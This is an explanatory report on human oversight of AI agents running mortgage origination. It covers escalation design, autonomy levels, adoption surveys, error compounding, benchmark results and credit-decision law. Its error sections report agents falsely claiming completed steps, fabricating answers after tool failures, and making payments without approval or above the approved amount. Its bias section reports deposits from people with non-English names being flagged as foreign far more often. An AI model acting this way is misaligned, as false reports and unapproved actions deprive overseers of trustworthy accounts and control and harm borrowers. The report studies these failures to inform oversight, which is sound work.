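# Human oversight of AI agents that run whole banking processes, and the escalation of exceptions to staff

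## How banks hand a whole process to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out a sequence of steps, working with software tools and changing records as it goes. Before agents, banks mostly used language models to produce text, such as a file summary or a draft letter, and staff decided what to do with it. An agent can also update the file, send the letter and start the next task. A bank can therefore try to give it an end-to-end process, such as handling a mortgage from application to funding.

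In the usual design, the agent finishes the ordinary cases and staff handle the exceptions. An exception is a case that fails the conditions for finishing without a person, for example because the payslips don't match the stated salary or the loan is above a set amount. Sending the case, or one decision in it, to a member of staff is an escalation. The condition that causes an escalation is a trigger, the person who receives and decides the case is the reviewer, and the share of all cases that go to staff is the escalation rate. A case that the agent finishes without any escalation is an unreviewed case.

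### From application to funding

Mortgage origination is the work a lender does between receiving an application and paying out the loan. The stage names below are American. In England, much the same work is called valuation, conveyancing and completion.

The process starts with the application. A loan officer used to take the borrower through a form covering income, debts, the property and the amount wanted, then type the answers into the lender's system. An agent can do this by chat or phone, ask about a gap in the employment history, and open the file. The next step is collecting documents. A processor (the clerk who assembles the loan file) used to send the borrower a list, chase whatever was missing, and open each attachment to check that it was the right document for the right month. An agent can sort the attachments as they arrive and tell the borrower within a minute if a payslip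 is out of date.

Income and asset checks take more thought. The processor calculated monthly income from the payslips, decided whether overtime or a bonus counted under the lender's policy, and read bank statements to see where the deposit came from and how the borrower spent money. The Australian bank Westpac uses agents for this work. In August 2026 its chief data, digital and AI officer, Andrew McMullan, told a conference that the bank processes more than 32,000 payslips and 1.5 million transactions a week for loan and card applications. According to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*, one agent extracts the figures from a payslip and another checks them against policy and the required calculations. An "account scrutiny agent" classifies the transactions on a mortgage applicant's bank statements. A banker reviews the output before the application continues.

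The credit report needed little labour even before agents, since the lender's software could order it from a credit bureau and staff only had to read it. That leaves an agent to compare the report with the application, looking for discrepancies such as a car loan that appears only on the report, and to write to the borrower asking for an explanation.

Two stages concern the property. An appraisal estimates what the home is worth, and so what the lender could recover by selling it. Staff ordered the appraisal and checked the report for weak comparisons with recent sales nearby. The title search checks public records to confirm that the seller owns the property and that nobody else, such as a tax office or an unpaid builder, has a claim on it. A title company or lawyer did the search, and the processor followed up any problems. An agent can place both orders, read both reports and flag a claim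 that someone must settle before the sale, but it does not replace the lawyer. Statistical valuation sometimes replaces the appraiser's visit, but lenders can use it without an agent. Euromoney's *Europe's best for mortgage/home loans 2026* (2026) mentions the instant property appraisals that the Dutch bank ING has launched in Germany, but these are not in themselves evidence that ING uses an agent.

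Underwriting is the decision whether to lend and on what terms. Traditionally, an underwriter weighed income against debts and the loan against the value of the home, checked the file against the lender's policy, and wrote up the reasons. An agent can assemble the file, run the lender's scoring software, flag departures from policy and draft a recommendation. Approvals usually come with conditions, such as a letter explaining a large deposit or proof of buildings insurance. Processors collected these one at a time and took them back to the underwriter. An agent can request each item, match it to its condition and, if the lender allows it, mark the condition as met.

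Before the borrower signs at closing, staff prepare the documents and check that the rate, fees and names match the approved terms. An agent can make the same comparison. The bank then releases the money, a step called funding. Banks apply the maker-checker rule here, which bars the person who prepares a transaction from approving it, so one employee enters the payment and another releases it. If an agent prepares the payment, it takes the role of maker and leaves the role of checker to a person.

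Westpac and ING have described using agents only for the middle of this process, from handling the documents to passing the case to an underwriter.

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 mortgage applications a month and its agent performs 12 steps on each. Both figures are assumed, here and wherever this lender reappears. The 12 steps are the ten stages just described, with income counted separately from assets, and issuing conditions counted separately from clearing them. The agent therefore performs 24,000 steps a month, or a little over 1,100 each working day.

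### What lenders had already automated

Mortgage lenders automated parts of this work long before language models. The simplest tool is a script, a program that repeats fixed instructions, such as copying the number in one box to a particular field and sending the standard letter if the box is empty. Scripts are cheap and consistent, but they stop or copy the wrong number when an employer redesigns its payslip.

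Credit scores and underwriting engines do a narrower job than agents. A credit score condenses a borrower's credit report into one number that ranks the risk of missed payments. An automated underwriting engine checks the completed application, credit data and loan terms against a set of lending criteria. A well-known American engine is Desktop Underwriter, which dates from the 1990s and comes from Fannie Mae, a government-backed buyer of mortgages. It returns a recommendation and a list of things the lender must verify. With an engine alone, someone still has to enter the right income figure at the start and gather the documents afterwards. An agent can handle these steps. It can call the engine as a tool, read the list it returns and start requesting the documents.

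An agent runs in a loop. The language model receives the goal, the contents of the file so far and a list of tools (search the document store, order a credit report, write to the borrower, update a field). The model requests a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. The loop ends when the work is complete or the case goes to staff. Nobody fixes the order of the steps in advance, so an agent can cope with a payslip in an unfamiliar layout, but two similar applications may go through different steps.

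Some products sold as agents do not work this way. In July 2026, Sheldon Mills published *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Mills (2026) complained that people apply the word "agentic" loosely, including to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. According to Mills, the software in a genuine agentic system decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask for human input.

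Westpac's payslip agents are hard to categorise by that test. McMullan described them classifying a payslip, reading it, extracting the data, running the calculations and checking the result against policy. The software may choose its own next step, but nothing in the description requires it to, and a fixed pipeline with a language model at each stage could do the same work. The difference matters to supervisors because staff can test a fixed sequence stage by stage, while an agent that chooses its own steps can make a mistake through a sequence no one has tested.

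Banks now talk about whole processes partly because agents can handle longer tasks. Mills cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software task that frontier models could complete alone about half the time. The length of that task, in the time a person would need, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The trend is clear enough, although no lender would accept that success rate in a mortgage file, and software tasks differ from lending.

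### Prior approval and monitoring

A bank can supervise an agent's action before or after it happens. Under prior approval, often called human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to agree before it acts. Under monitoring, or human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. The agent's mandate sets written limits on what it may do, for whom, and up to what amount, and specifies which actions need prior approval and which are monitored.

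The choice greatly affects staff workload. At the example lender, requiring prior approval of every step would mean 24,000 approvals a month, which would soon take up nearly all the approving staff's time. If staff approve only the lending decision, the number falls to 2,000. If they handle only exceptions, each percentage point added to the escalation rate means 20 more cases a month.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew the same conclusion for finance in general in a June 2026 speech, reported in CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. Her examples included payments and trading, where waiting for a person can defeat the purpose. A mortgage, by contrast, takes weeks, so a lender can wait for a person at a few of the steps.

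Mills expects retail firms to sort actions by risk, automating more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse and putting stronger controls on actions that are high in value or affect what the customer gets. For example, asking a borrower for the same payslip twice is much less serious than sending the loan to the wrong account. Mills also warns that human review is not a simple safeguard, because reviewers who are overloaded or badly informed may rely too readily on the model's output.

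### The five levels of autonomy

Mills arranges these possibilities on a scale of five levels, each named for the human's role. The software does most at level 5, where the human is an observer. Burges Salmon, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, traces the scale to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and advocacy centre at Columbia University. Mills's examples concern consumers' own finances, so the last column of the table illustrates how each level might apply to a mortgage lender.

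| Level and human role | What the AI does | Mills's example | At a mortgage lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Supports on demand | Summarises product terms | Summarises a tax return when the underwriter asks |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products as the user refines the request | Works through an irregular income with the processor |
| 3. Consultant | Leads, while the person gives guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | Recommends an outcome, and the underwriter decides |
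| 4. Approver | Acts, while the person signs off key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | Prepares the funding payment, and an employee releases it |
| 5. Observer | Executes, while the person monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | Clears a condition and logs it for staff to inspect later |

Prior approval corresponds to level 4 and monitoring to level 5. Handling by exception has no level of its own. In the usual design, an ordinary application stays at level 5 throughout, and an escalated one drops to level 4 or 3 when a reviewer takes over. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Mills describes the consultant level in one place as the AI recommending while the human decides, and in another as the system carrying out tasks and seeking guidance when necessary, which gives the agent rather more power.

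A level applies to a step in a process, so a bank that quotes one level for the whole process leaves out how the steps differ. ING's mortgage agent is an example. Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* reported that the bank piloted it in March 2026 and then prepared to extend it to live use. By June, some 50 mortgage specialists were working with it, according to DutchNews' *ING is first Dutch bank to use AI to check mortgage applications* (2026). ING describes an assistant that analyses an application, helps explain the possible outcomes and suggests ways to move the case forward, while an employee makes the final decision on every application. That puts the lending decision at level 3, in the version where the AI recommends and the human decides. But Computer Weekly also reported that the AI would take over gathering and checking documents and moving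 cases between systems. Those actions are at level 5 if no one approves them one by one.

ING tried the agent mainly on applications that would normally need manual assessment. The agent helps staff with these difficult cases, which is nearly the reverse of the usual design, in which the agent clears the simple cases and staff handle the difficult ones.

The pilot is also much more modest than the plans ING described earlier. About a year before the roll-out, its chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, told Computer Weekly that mortgage customers would no longer need to speak to a person and would use a digital agent to supply their data and complete credit checks. FStech's *All of ING's product fulfilment is likely to be impacted by agentic AI, says COO* describes a plan to have agents initiate and complete mortgage applications in the Netherlands and Germany. ING now says that the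 assistant will take on more operational tasks as the pilot grows, so the bank may still carry out those plans.

At Westpac, the banker who reviews the payslip agents' work is an approver if the agents deliver a finished income assessment for sign-off, but is closer to a consultant's client if the banker treats the assessment as advice. Mills has no name for that second role, which suggests the scale may not fit back-office work well. The "five agents" in the iTnews headline seem to include the payslip pair twice, once for home loans and once for credit cards. McMullan insisted that the agents are in production and are not prototypes, but was speaking at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which supplies the underlying technology. ING's public evidence is no more independent, and DutchNews reported the bank's claim of fewer errors without a figure.

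### How common it is

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is broader than the two banks' own descriptions. It is the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank conducts with the FCA, and was published on 26 October 2026. The regulators received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, and 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

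Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The same 80% used agents for decision support, but far fewer gave them autonomy. Some 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need a person's approval. Only 2%, or two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement. The shares overlap because firms could report more than one kind.

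Among the firms the regulators surveyed, productivity and coding agents for internal use were the most widespread. Agents handled automated customer communications at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for any one of approving customer outcomes, initiating payments or executing trades. In a mortgage, approving the customer outcome is underwriting and initiating the payment is funding. An agent has to do both to run the process end to end, so no more than 9% of firms expected to have one doing that within the year.

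These percentages describe the firms that took part, not the whole UK sector, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI may well be the ones that use it more. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed, so the two figures are not closely comparable. The survey also counts firms rather than systems, so a bank with one small agent counts the same as a bank with hundreds. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten largest users account for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. Nor does the share of firms using AI show how many cases agents finish alone, or how many of those they get wrong.

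Surveys elsewhere give very different numbers. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that a Hong Kong study, which ran from January to July 2026, found 13% of financial institutions already using agentic AI and 56% planning to. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) gives the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimate that 52% of firms are experimenting with it. Some of the difference must be real, but "experimenting" is easier to meet than "using", and "agentic" is loose enough that each respondent can decide what counts.

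SaaScada asked a stricter question of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks. It sells core banking software, so it has an interest in finding banks unprepared. *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI*, published by The Paypers, reports that only 31% were deploying any AI in core operations or decisions. Between 37% and 42% still relied heavily on manual processing and exception handling for routine jobs such as standing orders and daily interest. A bank whose programmers use a coding agent would count towards the regulators' 80% but might not count towards SaaScada's 31%.

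## How agents go wrong over many steps, and how often

Banks have published little about how often their agents make mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from tests on simulated work. A tired loan processor could make many of the same mistakes. But an agent carries straight on to the next step, and unless someone reviews the case, the bank may pay out the loan without catching the mistake. The most important errors are material errors, which change a customer's outcome, break a legal duty or cost the bank money.

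### Five kinds of error in a mortgage file

Some errors start when a model reads a document. In *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of how accurately models transcribe financial documents, one model transcribed a printed 21,429,000 as 21,829,000. In a mortgage application, the same kind of error could record a $7,400 payslip as $6,400. A model can also read a figure correctly but take it from the wrong place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted every string on cheques that looked like a date, producing 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. That model is now old, but the same error could occur with payslips, which print this month's pay next to the total for the year. Omissions are harder to notice. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) includes a clean page from which a model dropped one label and its 25% weight but kept the labels around it.

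If an agent misreads an applicant's income, a later step has a good chance of exposing the error, because the application form and the salary deposits on the bank statement contain much the same information. The check only helps if the agent stops when the two don't match.

An agent can also get every figure right and apply the wrong rule. For example, a lender might change how it counts bonus income in June, but the agent keeps retrieving the May policy. National Mortgage News' *AI marketing might create mortgage adoption hesitancy* describes how a customer can look ineligible only because the agent used outdated data or the wrong guidelines. Agents can also mishandle rules that affect one another. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents on customer service at a simulated bank. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a card charge and raise a credit limit. The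 bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is open, yet many agents opened the dispute first because they followed the order of the customer's requests. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) adds that a single model may miss a policy breach when it has to infer the decisive fact rather than read it.

Later steps seldom reveal policy errors because they usually use the same policy documents. An underwriting engine with its own current rules would catch some of these errors.

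Combining two customers' records is a rarer mistake, or at least a less studied one. Deloitte gives the example of a customer service agent that recalls one person's details while answering another, but does not measure how often this happens. In a mortgage file, an agent might attribute a son's car loan to his father because they share a name and address. Comparing dates of birth on the credit report would expose the error, but if the agent has already written to the father about the son's debts, no later step can undo the breach of privacy.

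Agents' tools can also fail. A failure that the agent reports, such as a timeout, does little harm. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or unsuitable information without adequate warning. Its example is a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". A mortgage agent might receive only the first page of a borrower's transactions and conclude that there are no loan repayments. The credit report may reveal the missing loan, but only if its lender reports to the bureau.

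Researchers have deliberately broken agents' tools to measure how the agents respond. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of such runs ended with a confident invented answer, because the agent had accepted the bad data when it first received it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a similar range, 10% to 25%, for agents that stated a value they did not have or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and adding one sentence to the agent's instructions cut it to about a tenth.

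*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports less encouraging results for warnings. The agent still reported the doubtful number in 64.4% of the runs in which a consistency check warned it that a result had failed. The results may differ because this tool had returned a plausible number, which gave the agent something to report. The paper's remedy is to let ordinary software decide what happens to a failed result.

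Finally, an agent may report a step as done when it isn't. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave agents 50 tasks at two simulated banks, including the sale of a truck that secured a loan. In one attempt, the agent told the customer that the bank's lien (its legal claim on the truck) "has been released" when it had only asked another department to sign the release. A mortgage agent could mark the insurance condition as met when it had only requested the certificate. The check before closing would catch this only if it included opening the certificate rather than relying on the status field.

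False claims of success make up a large share of ag
failures in some tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined agents working with simulated personal apps. Among those that explicitly announced completion, 75.8% of failures were claims of success that the database contradicted. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores false completion claims in its published model assessments, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misbehaviours it has seen in coding work.

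### One misread income, from payslip to refusal

The debt-to-income ratio is a borrower's monthly debt payments, including the proposed mortgage, divided by monthly income before tax. Suppose a borrower earns $7,400 a month and would owe $2,900 a month, and the lender refuses anyone above 43%. The true ratio is 2,900 / 7,400, or 39.2%, so the borrower qualifies. If the agent misreads the income as $6,400, the ratio becomes 45.3% and the agent recommends refusal.

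The agent then drafts the letter, which gives the reason as excessive debt in relation to income. That reason follows from the agent's calculation, but it is false for this borrower. Every step after the first was correct, so an underwriter who reads only the summary sees no inconsistency. The borrower may also miss the error unless the letter shows the income figure.

Whether a misreading changes the decision depends on how close the applicant is to the limit. With debts of $2,900, the ratio exceeds 43% only when income falls below about $6,744, so reading $7,400 as $7,000 puts a wrong number in the file but doesn't change the decision. Misreadings that overstate income are harder to discover. If the agent reads $6,400 as $7,400, the lender approves someone its policy would refuse, and that customer has no reason to complain.

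Changing a model can make the reasons for an earlier decision even harder to establish. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports a credit experiment in which a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold. The refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal, and its explanation did not account for it. An employee who reran the case to investigate a complaint might therefore find no error and no valid reason for the refusal.

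Agents are not yet good at repairing this kind of damage. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, a reconsideration, the agent must correct the reasons behind an adverse decision and identify what needs amending before review. Four models tried it eight times each, and 3 of the 32 attempts passed in full. In another 25, the agent reached an acceptable main decision but left required actions unfinished.

### What 12 steps do to a small error rate

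Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, quoted in National Mortgage News, found that agents did well on parts of a complex project but struggled when people joined the tasks together without review, because the risk of error compounds. The example lender is assumed to handle 2,000 applications a month, with 12 steps on each. If its agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, the chance that a file has no error is 0.995 to the 12th power, or 94.2%. The other 5.8% of files, about 117 a month, would contain at least one error.

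| Assumed accuracy per step | Files with no error | Files with an error, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.6% | 227 |
| 99.5% | 94.2% | 117 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 24 |

If an agent gets 99% of steps right, 11.4% of files contain an error. To keep that share to 1%, it would need to get 99.92% of steps right. These figures include files with any error, material or not, and assume that no later step corrects an earlier one.

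The multiplication also assumes independence, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, which is rarely true. A blurred scan can spoil the income check, the asset check and the clearing of conditions in a single file. The lender should still expect an average of 120 errors a month (24,000 steps at 0.5%), but in fewer files. If no two errors shared a file, they would affect 120 files, so the figure of 117, which assumes independence, is close to the maximum.

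Errors with a cause that many files share are more worrying. If errors were independent across files too, the monthly count would fall between about 106 and 128 in roughly two months out of three. But an agent could also average 99.5% by getting 11 steps always right and 6% of income checks wrong because it misapplies the overtime rule. It would then make the same mistake in 120 files a month, all belonging to people who work overtime. If a large employer then changed its payslip, the count could jump within days.

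In mortgage work, models that answer a question wrongly for one set of documents are more likely to answer it wrongly for another. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that loan officers ask, such as which deposits count as large, using two sets of documents for each combination of question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on the second set 76% of the time when it had been wrong on the first, and 7.1% of the time when it had been right, a ratio of 10.7. For the other models, the ratio ran from 3.0 to 6.8. Some of this must be because certain questions are harder, but the effect on a lender is much the same, since the agent will get a hard question wrong for one borrower after another.

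Shared errors can also affect particular groups. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits from people with different names and asked the models which deposits might be of foreign origin. Across the seven models, deposits received that label in 15.7% of cases with English names and 74.0% of cases with non-English names. At a lender, people with non-English names could face many more requests to explain where their money came from.

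Having a second agent check the work, as Westpac described for payslips, also helps less when the two agents' errors are correlated. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors independently, together they miss 0.25%. If both run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors, together they could miss nearly 5%.

### Test results on banking work

The best-known tests of agents that deal with customers belong to the τ-bench family, from the software company Sierra. The earlier versions cover airlines, shops and telecoms, and leading models now routinely complete over 80% of those tasks on one try. The banking version, which Shi and colleagues built, is much harder. It has 97 tasks, and a typical one requires 9.5 tool calls and information from about 19 of the simulated bank's 698 documents. The agent has to search for the rules and some of its tools. It passes if the bank's database ends up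 in exactly the right state.

In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best result, completing 25.5% of tasks on one try. When Shi and colleagues counted only tasks that an agent completed on all of four separate tries, the best result was 13.4%. Even when they gave the agents the necessary documents at the outset, the best model completed only 39.7% of tasks. Unwarranted assumptions and poor searching accounted for roughly 23% of failures, and interacting products or policies for 14.5%. About 4% came from believing customers' false claims, such as that the bank had approved a dispute it was still investigating.

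Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on one try and 20.6% on all four tries. Three models now score just above 50% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. That is double the best result in March, but Qwen3.8 Max still fails nearly half the tasks.

Rupawalla's test, from October 2026, is closer to the work of a bank's back office. The tasks include funding loans, settling payoffs and releasing collateral. The agent works from a single assignment in half of the tasks, and in the rest it assists a simulated manager who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. Four models attempted each task eight times. To pass fully, a model had to get the decision, the transactions, the permissions and the messages all right.

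| Model | Single assignment: attempts passed | Single assignment: tasks passed all 8 times | With a manager: attempts passed | With a manager: tasks passed all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 |

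Sol and Grok were unreliable in different ways when they repeated tasks. If Sol had the same 55% chance of passing every single-assignment attempt, it would pass all eight attempts at a task less than 1% of the time. It did so on 32% of the tasks, and it never passed another five. A bank could therefore give Sol the tasks it does well and keep the others. With the manager, Grok passed 22 of 25 tasks at least once but none every time, so the bank could predict little about the next case from a successful trial.

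An agent can be consistent and still be wrong most of the time. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores higher for consistent outcomes than one with 78.5% accuracy, presumably because the less accurate agent keeps failing the same tasks.

Agents in Rupawalla's test often made an acceptable main decision but left required actions incomplete. On the single assignments, this happened in 173 of the 574 attempts with an acceptable main decision, or 30%. In one task, the agent had to credit a merchant for returned goods and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it charged the fees twice, once by deducting them from the credit and again as a separate charge. On nine tasks that required approval for payments, Gemini, Sol and Opus paid without approval or in the wrong amount in 41 of the 188 attempts in which they paid. Grok, the weakest model overall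 on single assignments, did so in none of 67.

Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet run financial workflows unsupervised, and the results support that for these tasks. Two of the tested models, Sol and Opus, also graded the work. Opus gave Sol almost the same single-assignment score as Sol gave itself, so self-grading does not seem to explain Sol's lead. The tasks are private, which prevents developers from training on them but also makes them hard for outsiders to check.

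*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow the required procedure while reaching the right result. For instance, when a customer reports an unauthorised payment, American rules may require the bank to explain that it needs written confirmation and where to send it. An agent can file the dispute correctly but omit this explanation. In the banking tasks, 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 5.7% also met every procedural requirement. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, since one failed item of any severity fails the whole run, and the seven models tested were not the newest. Even so, a bank that checked only final outcomes would have accepted nearly all of these runs.

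MortarBench comes closest to mortgage work, though it tests answers to questions rather than the whole process. The best model scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for lists. Having the model rate its confidence in each transaction and dropping the doubtful ones raised the score to 83.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included at least one wrong transaction in 36.7% of its lists but never left out a right one. Such errors would annoy borrowers more than they would endanger the lender. The mortgage software company Tidalwave helped fund the study and employs some of its co-authors.

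### What the tests leave out

None of these results can replace the 99.5% assumed in the calculation. Sol's 55%, spread evenly over the 33 tool calls in a typical model solution, corresponds to about 98.2% per call, so 99.5% per mortgage step is not obviously pessimistic. But ordinary applications should be easier than the tests, because test designers choose difficult cases on purpose. Toles and colleagues, for example, arranged for half their list questions to have something to find. The tests also compare models with one another, not with experienced processors, who make mistakes too.

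The tests are too easy in other respects. The bank statements in MortarBench are synthetic and arrive as neatly structured data, so the agent never has to read a crooked photograph of a payslip. Tests of document reading include damaged pages but stop before the lending decision. So neither kind of test covers a misread income that leads to a refusal.

Bank systems are also messier than simulations. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that finding the right files and delivering output to the right place limited agents more than arithmetic did. Agents also had trouble logging in, even though the simulated office left out service outages and most of the complications of identity management. *From Tasks to Teams* says that ordinary finance benchmarks miss the hazards of stale data and of agents interfering with one another's work.

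The answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton removed 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because of faults in the grading or the instructions. Some of these tasks rewarded agents for cancelling flights against the airline's policy.

For a lender, the most serious omission is the cost of each error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms report how severe errors are as well as how frequent, without merging the measures into one score. In Rupawalla's results, six attempts all scored zero although their errors differed in severity. In five of them, Sol paid off a truck loan with $20.47 less than the approved amount, although the smaller figure was the correct one. In the sixth, on another task, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650.

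## What the law and bank supervisors require people to do

When an agent refuses a borrower because it misread a payslip, the bank may have to give the borrower an explanation, a review by a person, or both, depending on the country. No general rule in the EU, the UK or the US requires a person to approve each step that led to the refusal. The binding duties apply to a few decisions about customers. Supervisors' expectations cover more of how a bank runs its agent, but most of what supervisors published in 2026 is guidance that creates no new obligations.

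### The right to a person in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So an agent can sometimes lawfully refuse a mortgage, with a person getting involved only if the applicant asks.

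Article 22 does not apply when a person really takes the decision. The EU's data protection authorities explain in their guidelines on automated decisions that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an underwriter signs whatever the agent recommends, Article 22 would still apply to the bank.

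The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

That ruling concerned a score from an outside company, but its reasoning could also cover an agent inside the bank. If underwriters nearly always follow the agent's recommendation, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. Suppose the example lender's underwriters agreed with the agent on all of the assumed 2,000 applications in a month. The agent might have been right every time, but the lender would need other evidence that someone had considered the files, such as notes or the time spent on each.

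In a second case, involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A bank whose agent chooses its own steps therefore needs a record of the steps the agent took for each applicant, since they may differ from the usual process.

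The UK had almost the same rule until February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. A lender may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, provided it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. These limits could affect mortgage lending, because a year of bank statements may include payments to a fertility clinic, a mosque or a union. An agent that classifies every transaction could process such data even if nobody at the bank intended it.

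### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own agent has both sets of duties.

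Neither article requires a person to approve every credit decision in advance. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. A bank could probably satisfy both articles by having staff monitor the agent, as long as they have the time and power to step in.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group of stand-alone systems that includes credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026). The delay covers deployers as well as providers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Until then, the Act's main requirement concerning a bank's staff is the weaker one that the bank take measures to support their AI literacy.

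The postponement gives banks 16 extra months, and some systems may be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already in use on the new date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A mortgage agent that a bank starts using in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for a while. How long is hard to predict, because banks may replace the language model inside an agent every few months, and a bank and its regulator could easily disagree about whether a new model is a significant design change.

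Some agents in the process may not count as high-risk. Article 6 exempts systems that only carry out narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Sorting a borrower's attachments probably qualifies. Classifying transactions to judge how the borrower manages money looks much more like profiling.

### Reasons for a refusal in the US

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify a mortgage applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses the application, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot simply cite its internal policy or a failing score. Federal law gives a refused applicant no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

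Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The rule does not specify a human reviewer, but it limits automation because a lender cannot safely use an agent whose refusals it cannot trace. Asking the language model afterwards why it refused someone is a poor way to comply, since the model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. A safer design has ordinary software apply the lender's limits and record which one the applicant failed.

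Even then, a letter can comply with the rule and still rest on a factual error. The agent that misread $7,400 as $6,400 did consider debt in relation to income, so the reason it gave arguably meets the rule even though the income figure is wrong. Regulation B also excuses some inadvertent errors in these notices if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them and corrects the error once it is discovered. A lender that never checked how well its agent reads payslips would have trouble relying on that excuse.

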